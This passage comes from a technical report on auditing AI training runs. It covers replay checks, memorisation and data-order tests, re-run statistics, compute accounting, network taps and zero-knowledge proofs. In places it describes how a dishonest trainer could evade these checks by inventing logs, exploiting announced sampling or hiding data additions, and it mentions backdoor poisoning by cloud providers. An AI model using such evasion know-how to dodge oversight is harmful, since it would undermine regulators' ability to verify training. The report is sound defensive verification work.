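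| Honest runs rejected, logged statistics only | 5.2% | 6.7% | 9.6% |

Replay alone performed as well as the full set of checks on two of the networks and slightly better on the photo classifier. For the statistics-only rows, the team tuned the thresholds to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, but the rejection rate exceeded that limit when they tested the thresholds with a new reference run. Most of the excess came from one unusual reference run for each network, so a single reference run is a poor guide to normal variation.

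Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

### Why an invented log can pass

The statistics worked best against sign flipping, which damages every step in a predictable way. The relevant check uses the "effective signal" of a gradient:

$$\eta = \frac{\bar g^2}{\bar g^2 + \sigma^2}$$

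where $\bar g$ is the mean of the gradient's entries and σ is their standard deviation. If a trainer flips a random share s of the entries, the mean shrinks to 1 − 2s times its former value, but the average squared entry stays the same. The effective signal therefore falls to (1 − 2s)² of its honest level, which is 64% when s is 10% and 16% when s is 30%. The auditor rejected runs below 40% of the reference level. This caught every run with 30% or more of the signs flipped, but at 10% it caught none on two of the networks and 29% on the third.

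No statistical detector could reliably identify invented logs. The trainer made these logs by copying the statistics from the last genuine epoch and adding a little noise, which was also enough to evade the check for copied stretches. In randomly chosen pairs of runs, one honest and one with an invented ending, the detectors gave the invented one the higher anomaly score at most 56% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so no threshold on these scores can produce a useful test.

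Replay exposed the same runs because no computation connected their checkpoints. When the trainer had invented half the run, the auditor caught every run. With 30% invented, 2–4% of the runs passed, and with 10% invented, 31–47% did, mostly because none of the ten segments the auditor drew was invented. One run passed even though the auditor drew a partly invented segment. The trainer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the error was within the loose tolerance for that network.

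The evidence comes from very small networks and from trainers who did not adapt to the replay check. A trainer who did adapt could exploit a gap in the protocol. If the auditor makes a fixed number of draws and announces them epoch by epoch, the trainer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. The auditor would close this gap by giving every segment the same independent chance of being checked.

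The result is discouraging for lock-free runs, because the trainer writes the log and the replay that exposed invented logs is unreliable for such runs. The auditor can still collect the statistics, and an honest run might well pass, since a stale gradient is still a real gradient.

### Traces of the data in the checkpoints

An auditor can avoid relying on the trainer's statistics by testing the weights directly. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the fact that a model temporarily predicts an example better just after training on it. They define the memorisation of an example d at checkpoint W as

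$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the held-out examples come from the same source but play no part in training. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 at two neighbouring checkpoints, and the loss on d falls from 3.18 to 3.05 between them. Memorisation of d rises from 0.02 to 0.15, which suggests that the trainer used d in that segment. One example proves little because individual losses are noisy, so the auditor samples many.

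To test the declared data order, the auditor takes examples that the trainer assigns to a segment and counts how many show a rise larger than the median for the whole training set. If the declared order were unrelated to the real one, about half would. With 100 examples, the chance of 65 or more would then be about 0.2%, so a count that high would be good evidence that the declared order is at least partly right.

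Another test looks for skipped data. The auditor finds the rise in memorisation that only the lowest tenth of held-out examples fall below, then calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of declared examples below that level}}{\text{share of held-out examples below that level}}$$

Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so if the trainer skipped a share κ of the segment, λ should be at least κ. If 3% of the declared examples fall below the level, λ is 0.03/0.10 = 0.3, and the trainer skipped at most about 30%. A high λ doesn't prove skipping, because a model trained on all the declared examples may also have memorised some of them weakly. Choi and colleagues use λ to choose segments for replay.

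The method was tested on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The model's memorisation of the data from each segment between checkpoints was highest at the end of that segment. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to distinguish complete segments from ones where the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The test also detected checkpoints that a trainer had faked by blending two real ones, although the fakes had normal-looking losses.

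The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion weights. In a model with 70 million weights, the pattern faded towards the end of training, and λ was too high to be useful even when the trainer had skipped nothing. With a 1% sample, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, and the auditor doesn't have to repeat any training.

### Whether the memorisation test needs the order of updates

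The memorisation test requires a record of which examples the trainer used between two checkpoints, but not their order or the version of the weights that each worker read. A lock-free trainer could therefore meet the test's requirements by logging the batches and letting all workers finish their current batch before each checkpoint. Without that pause, 64 workers could each have a batch in progress at the checkpoint, and up to 6.4% of the data in a 1,000-batch segment could be assigned to the wrong segment.

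Lost updates could weaken the test, because an example whose whole update was lost would look like a skipped one. In a dense network, another worker would usually erase only part of an update, so some trace should remain. Choi and colleagues did not test lock-free runs, so an auditor would first have to measure how strong the pattern is in honest lock-free runs.

Their full protocol also requires the trainer to derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, so changing one bit of the data changes both. This prevents a trainer from finishing the run and then constructing a different dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. The auditor also replays suspicious segments and checks that the results match within a tolerance. Honest replays don't have to be bit-exact, but the differences between them must be small, which is hard to guarantee in a lock-free run.

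The hash rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning because nobody can hash the data beforehand. The full protocol therefore doesn't cover the stage of training where auditors are most likely to encounter asynchrony.

### Data that the trainer did not declare

Memorisation tests can show that declared data is missing, but they cannot rule out undeclared data, because the auditor can test only examples that someone supplies. When Choi and colleagues secretly increased the data in one GPT-2 segment by half, or added 5% of computer code, the memorisation test showed no difference. But the distance between the segment's two checkpoints was unusually large, and replaying the segment confirmed the addition.

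A trainer could avoid that warning sign by adding data to every segment, so that none stands out, or by skipping as much declared data as it adds. Choi and colleagues also say their method cannot yet detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted documents or examples that plant a backdoor.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) also reject memorisation patterns as sufficient evidence, because a valid pattern doesn't rule out undeclared data. Their alternative is to record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay a random sample of updates. This slowed training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. But the method treats every update as a function of the previous weights, the optimizer state and the batch, so it doesn't solve the problem of a missing schedule.

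### Testing the finished model

Some evidence of the data order survives in the final weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that language models give slightly higher probabilities to text that came later in training. Their test needs no checkpoints. It measures the rank correlation between the examples' positions in the training order and the probabilities the finished model gives them.

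The correlations were only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a million examples, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.001, so a value of 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues could get the same certainty from about a tenth as much data by comparing the probabilities with those from an independently trained model, which shows how predictable each text is in general.

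The test has already contradicted a developer's documentation. EleutherAI, a research group, describes its model pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the model's probabilities followed the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real connection). An auditor could find a similar error in an asynchronous run, because delays barely change the overall order. Even a delay of 1,200 updates would move an example by less than 1% of this model's 143,000-step run.

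The method assumes that the data was shuffled at random before training. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed it for developers who suspect others of using their models and have no reason to falsify their own data order. A trainer under audit does have a reason, and could produce a strong correlation by sorting any collection of text by the finished model's probabilities and presenting the result as the training order. The trainer must therefore commit to the order before the run. It need not reveal all its data, since the test also works on a subset, such as the relative order of Wikipedia articles.

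As with the memorisation test, a strong result shows that the trainer used the listed data in roughly the listed order. It doesn't show that the trainer used every listed example or that it used no other data.

### Comparing the run with honest re-runs

A more general approach is to repeat the declared procedure several times and see whether the trainer's run stands out from the re-runs. The null hypothesis is that the trainer's run and the re-runs come from the same distribution, meaning that they share the procedure, data and settings and differ only through chance, including the schedule.

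Before looking at the results, the auditor chooses one measure of how unusual a run is, such as how far its loss is from the median of all the runs. If the null hypothesis is true, the trainer's run is as likely as any re-run to be the most unusual. With m re-runs, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of re-runs at least as unusual as the trainer's run}}{m + 1}$$

The numerator is at least 1, so p is at least 1/(m + 1), however unusual the trainer's run looks. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random reshufflings of a data order.

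| Honest re-runs | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

An auditor who wants to reject at most 5% of honest trainers therefore needs at least 19 re-runs, which take 19 times the original computation if each covers the whole run. Re-running a segment that is a thousandth of the run 19 times takes only 1.9% of the original computation. But if the auditor tests ten segments, with independent tests at 5% each, an honest trainer would fail at least one 40% of the time. Keeping the overall rate below 5% requires a threshold of about 0.5% per segment, and so 199 re-runs of each, which together take about twice the original computation.

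An auditor can get smaller p-values from fewer re-runs by assuming that the results follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but real training runs may not follow it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten honest runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was generally consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. An auditor who fitted a bell curve to the other eight would probably have rejected both.

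Re-runs have worked well for detecting large deviations. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the same short stretch of training to several cloud providers and compares the models they return. Models from honest providers should form a cluster. In a test where half the providers each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers.

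That method assumes that the providers do not collude or plant the same backdoor. It also compares models in pairs. Seven models make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent evidence because they share models, and any p-value below 1/7 depends on further assumptions.

Subtler manipulation is harder to catch. In *OVIG*'s tests, a provider who tried to steer a language model towards chosen wrong answers succeeded 86% of the time with no check. A memorisation test left that rate unchanged, while comparison with six honest replicas lowered it to 64%.

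As with a fixed tolerance, more re-runs do not expose a trainer who changes a few examples but stays within the normal range. If a run passes the test, the auditor has found no evidence of cheating with that measure, but the trainer may still have departed from the declared procedure.

### Matching the timing

In asynchronous training, the re-runs must also have the same distribution of schedules as the trainer's run. Otherwise the null hypothesis is false even for an honest trainer. In the earlier example, two workers each update a weight that starts at 1. On the trainer's cluster, both workers usually read the weight before either writes, which gives 0.80. If one of the auditor's workers is much slower than the other, all 19 re-runs might give 0.81. The trainer's 0.80 would be the most unusual of the 20 results, and the auditor would reject an honest run at the 5% level.

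The auditor can also make the opposite error and accept a dishonest result. If the auditor's cluster has more erratic delays than the trainer's, the re-runs vary more, and a dishonest result can fall within their range. Huang and colleagues showed that timing can matter in practice when a one-second pause after each update changed the learning curves of a game-playing system.

Even without asynchrony, a poorly matched reference can cause false alarms. In one of *SciCheck*'s control experiments, the auditor trained the reference model for the same number of epochs as the trainer instead of the same number of steps. The auditor had less data, so the reference run was shorter. The check for weakened gradients then rejected 8.9% of honest physics classifiers, up from none.

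The auditor therefore needs the trainer's own cluster or a close copy of it, as when calibrating a tolerance. The auditor could instead add artificial delays to reproduce the staleness that the trainer reports, but the result would depend on whether that report is true.

### Smaller models as a cheaper reference

Re-running a large model's training nineteen times is rarely affordable, but small models can stand in for some purposes. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes families of models whose size and training length grow together to make the best use of computation. Rescaling the loss curves to end at the same point made them nearly coincide, and most of the remaining variation came from random seeds rather than model size. *Abra* (2026) reports the same pattern for image generators, and *Scaling with Collapse* (2025)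 finds that departures from the shared curve are a useful sign of problems in language-model training.

An auditor could use this to check the loss curve of a large run. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so a model with 1% of the large model's weights and 1% of its data needs about 0.01% of its computation, and 19 such models need about 0.2%. The auditor should recompute the large model's losses from its checkpoints, because the trainer could have made up the reported curve.

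Small models may also help identify honest but unstable runs. Van der Wal and colleagues used patterns in the weights of models with 31 to 160 million parameters to interpret the runs of models with 410 million parameters, and both unstable runs stood out. Models with 14 million parameters were too small for this. The evidence is limited, because the researchers fitted their predictions to only ten large runs and needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

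An auditor who compares runs of different sizes cannot get an exact p-value, because the runs do not come from the same distribution. Rescaling also removes information, so if a trainer used 1.5 times the declared data throughout the run, the curve could keep much the same shape. The auditor would have to compare the actual losses to have a chance of noticing. Badly scaled settings, such as a poorly chosen learning rate, can also prevent an honest run's curve from matching.

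Lock-free training adds another difficulty, because the split of time between computing gradients and reading or writing weights depends on model size. Workers training a small model may therefore overlap more or less often than those training the large one, even on the same chips. The auditor would have to adjust the delays for each size and show on honest runs that the curves still match.

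## Choosing checks to fit the rule

An auditor doesn't always need to know exactly how a run produced its weights. Counting chips can be enough to check whether a trainer stayed below a compute limit. Checking a ban on certain documents requires far more precise evidence, because training on a handful of them can create a backdoor while the loss curve and the electricity bill look normal.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the auditor's work into two tasks. One is to check that the computing a trainer declares took place as described and followed the rules. The other is to check that there was no further large-scale computing, either on known chips or at hidden sites. Replay helps only with declared computing, so how much it can prove depends on the trainer's claim:

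| Claim | Bit-exact replay | Tolerance or statistics | Outside measurement | Effect of lock-free updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute stayed below a limit | Confirms declared work, misses undeclared runs | Often enough for declared work | Essential | Small |
| The trainer did not use certain data | Enough only if it covers every step | Misses small additions | Useful if it captures everything that enters the cluster | Large |
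| The trainer followed the declared method | Enough for the steps replayed | Catches large departures | Secure chips could be enough | Large without a log |
| The model came from this run | Enough if it covers the whole chain from a verified start | Good evidence of a link, but not of the full history | Secure chips could be enough | Moderate, because traces of the data order survive |

### Measuring total compute

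A chip can't exceed its maximum speed, so an auditor who knows how many chips a trainer has and how long they ran can calculate a ceiling on the compute. Suppose each chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second. In 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, 3,000 chips can perform at most

$$3{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 2.59 \times 10^{6} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, which is below a limit of 10^25. The auditor doesn't need to see the code, the data or the weights, and it makes no difference whether the training was lock-free. The trainer could still break the limit by continuing for another month or at another site, so the auditor has to keep track of both.

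With 10,000 chips, the ceiling is 2.6 × 10^25 and doesn't settle the question. The auditor then has to work out how much of the chips' time the declared runs explain, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. One approach assumes that the trainer used the chips efficiently:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{maximum operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

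Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful calculation. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, so a poor estimate can ruin the check. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the trainer declares 10^25 operations and the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the run accounts for 5.6 million of those chip-hours, and the remaining 1.6 million would be enough for another 3 × 10^24 operations. But if the real utilisation was 39%, the declared run used all the available time, leaving none for undeclared training.

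An honest but inefficient trainer could therefore look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such trainers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. Asynchronous training could lead to the opposite error because it keeps chips busier. An auditor who based the estimate on synchronous runs might underestimate utilisation and leave the trainer time for hidden work.

Power meters offer another estimate:

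$$\text{total operations} = \int P(t)\, e(t)\, dt$$

Here P is the chips' power use in watts and e is the number of operations they perform per joule. The value of e is hard to determine because it depends on the number format, the amount of data the chips move, their temperature and their clock speed. The estimate also includes operations that the chips repeat to save memory, so the auditor and the trainer have to agree on how much repetition to allow.

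The auditor could also check whether power use over time matches the pattern the declared run should produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as difficult when a state is trying to deceive the auditor, but more feasible if the auditor gets temporary access to the code. Asynchronous runs would probably be harder to recognise, because their workers don't all pause together to exchange results.

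Lock-free updates hardly change the amount of compute a trainer should declare, because computing a stale gradient takes as many operations as computing a fresh one. A common estimate for language models is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

Baker and colleagues warn that a trainer could declare work that the chips never did, to explain time they spent on something else. This is easier in a lock-free run without atomic additions, because the trainer could invent updates and claim that other workers had erased them. If 5% of the updates in a run of 10^25 operations were fictitious, the trainer would gain 5 × 10^23 operations, which is plenty for fine-tuning but far too little for a second run of the same size.

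### Finding undeclared runs

All of this assumes the auditor knows where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, and a single training run can increasingly be spread across many sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry a finished model's input and output text, but not the gradients of a large training run. Asynchronous methods make such a limit harder to set, because a link that is too slow for ordinary training may be fast enough for replicas that exchange updates only occasionally.

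Employees can also expose hidden runs. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and propose regular private meetings between staff and the auditor so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. Neither whistleblowing nor intelligence work depends on the order of a run's updates. Both are available sooner than most of the technical methods, but a trainer that shares information with only a few loyal employees might defeat them.

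### Recording what enters the cluster

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects compute totals to be too coarse to prevent covert AI development. The paper instead proposes collecting evidence of every piece of work the chips do.

The design places servers in a closed unit and puts a network tap, a device that copies passing data, on every connection to the outside. The taps send the auditor only hashes, while the trainer keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random and the trainer loads the matching data into an isolated computer room in its own building. The room contains three small clusters, one trusted by the trainer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each repeats the computation and checks whether it followed the rules. A result leaves the room only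 if all three clusters agree.

A unit can be as small as a few hundred chips for a service that runs finished models, but it may have to enclose the entire cluster for training. If it doesn't, the taps have to record the traffic between servers, which Baker and colleagues put at around 100 GB per second on each connection. At that rate, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample.

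Taps around a whole cluster could help enforce a ban on certain data, even in a lock-free run. If an auditor can search everything that entered the cluster, the order in which the workers used it doesn't matter. The search would have to cover all the captured data, not just a sample.

The auditor would also have to check that the machines held no banned data before the run began. Cankaya describes filling their memory and disks with random numbers, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of those numbers to confirm that nothing else is stored there. This would take tens of minutes for memory and hours for disks. Even then, a trainer could disguise banned text as something else, and Baker and colleagues note that a cluster can generate training data internally.

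Lock-free training is a bigger problem when the auditor wants to know what the chips did with the data. Cankaya's design needs exact replay, so trainers must avoid arithmetic whose result, like that of Hogwild! updates, depends on which operation finishes first. Cankaya is concerned about false alarms, but also that a trainer could hide information, such as the results of a secret run, in differences between the outgoing traffic and the auditor's replay.

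### Chips that report on themselves

Attested hardware could provide the evidence that replay can't. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved control software. That software records which program and data the chip used, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Checking the record doesn't require repeating the run, so in principle it would be just as valid for lock-free training.

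The auditor would still have to inspect the program. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished ones hidden in the data. They suggest requiring separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the update, and letting the update depend only on gradients. A lock-free program could probably meet this requirement, since each worker still computes a gradient and applies it.

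Security is the main obstacle to attestation. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD chips. If existing AI chips proved impossible to secure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya advises against trying to build AI chips that two rival states would both trust, and prefers to have each side's equipment check the other's. The obstacle is a particular problem for lock-free runs, because attestation is the only one of these methods that could reveal what happened inside a machine without repeating the computation.

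### Proofs about the finished model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the trainer commits to a model's weights, then proves that they achieve a claimed performance value on agreed text. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the work needed to certify a checkpoint's performance this way doesn't depend on how many steps the training took. The schedule doesn't matter either, because the proof concerns only the weights.

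For the same reason, the proof reveals little about where the weights came from. A stolen model, or one trained partly on banned data, could perform just as well. The method might be more useful combined with the memorisation tests by Choi and colleagues, which compare a model's losses at neighbouring checkpoints. *zkLLMPoT* supports statements comparing two checkpoints, so a trainer might be able to supply those results without handing over the weights. That would give an auditor of a lock-free run some confidential evidence that the trainer used the declared data, but couldn't rule out undeclared data.

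### A zero-knowledge protocol for training steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a more ambitious protocol that proves individual training steps. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of the training procedure. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
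3. During the run, the trainer hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step and links the hashes in a chain. The auditor's network taps separately hash the traffic between machines.
4. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and only then reveals the secret number, which determines the steps, layers and values to check.
5. For each chosen step, the trainer reloads the stored weights and repeats the calculation. A public program checks the results against the hashes and produces a proof, which the auditor can verify in milliseconds on a laptop.

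The program saves work by recalculating only a random sample of the values in each matrix multiplication. If 1% of the values are wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 misses all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. The program also imitates the chip's rounding. Earlier systems converted the model to simpler arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of checking a training run for a model the size of Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) with a training budget of $100 million. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. A mixture of 10,610 checks, most of them covering a single operation, would cost about $326,000. The trainer's overhead would be 2–10% of the budget, mostly for making the arithmetic deterministic.

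Checking only a compute limit would be cheaper, at $15,000 to $25,000. The trainer would commit to a maximum number of operations, and each proof would confirm that the running total was still below it. If the trainer secretly used α times as much data as it had declared, the chance of catching this with Q checks would be

$$P = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

because each randomly chosen batch has a 1/α chance of coming from the declared data. Seven checks would catch a doubling of the data with 99% probability, and 49 would catch a 10% increase. The taps would reveal undeclared steps, because machines in a synchronous run exchange data at every step and the auditor can count the exchanges.

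Like any audit that samples steps, the protocol could easily miss a rare violation. If one step in a run of 100,000 were false, checking 1,000 steps would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

A lock-free run couldn't use this protocol, because it has no definite weights from which to check a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave three other kinds of training to future work: reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. To extend the protocol to reinforcement learning, they suggest starting with mathematics and coding problems that a program can grade. The trainer would commit to the random seeds so that the auditor could have the model's answers reproduced.

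Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is proving a complete gradient calculation in the chips' own arithmetic. Their first goal is a model with just a million weights, and they say failure would force a redesign. The protocol is still a detailed plan with promising cost estimates, and a regulator could not yet require it.

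### What rules could ask of trainers

If regulators accept weaker evidence from runs that can't be repeated exactly, a trainer with something to hide has a reason to make its run unrepeatable. Regulators could prevent this by requiring training runs above a certain size to be deterministic. Some asynchronous methods would still be allowed, because a pipeline with a fixed delay is deterministic, and so is a reinforcement learner that works from recorded answers. Pretraining on identical chips in one data centre would probably be only modestly slower.

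The requirement would burden training across distant sites more, where variable delays are useful, and it could discourage new methods that regulators hadn't foreseen. Auditors would still need an isolated replay environment or zero-knowledge proofs to protect the trainer's weights and data. They would also encounter mismatches even when the trainer is honest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of ten million GPU-hours contains roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

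Regulators could instead let trainers vary the order of updates as long as they log it. This would suit replicas and reinforcement learning, whose logs are manageable, but it would effectively ban Hogwild!-style writes for large dense models. Logs also reveal how fast a trainer's machines are and how often they fail, which a company may want to keep secret. The trainer could keep the log on site and publish only hashes, but the auditor would still need independent evidence that the entries were true.

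A third possibility is to accept weaker checks and add a safety margin. If an auditor could measure compute only to within 30%, a trainer could stay safely below a limit of 10^25 operations by declaring no more than about 7.7 × 10^24. This option helps with confidentiality, because chip counts and power readings reveal much less about a model than replay does. It can also encourage trainers to train deterministically, since they could then use the full allowance, while a trainer whose run is harder to audit gets a lower limit. But a margin doesn't work for a ban on data, because a trainer allowed 30% less data could still include ten forbidden documents.

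The simplest option is to exempt small runs. Baker and colleagues focus on computing that takes thousands of chips and several months, which would spare most academic work and many small lock-free models. A trainer could try to get around the checks by splitting a large run into small ones, each starting from the previous one's weights, so regulators would have to add up all the compute used over a model's history. They might also have to monitor fairly small data centres, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. A small amount of fine-tuning can also give an existing model a dangerous skill. Exempting small runs is therefore much safer for a limit on compute than for a rule about data or methods.
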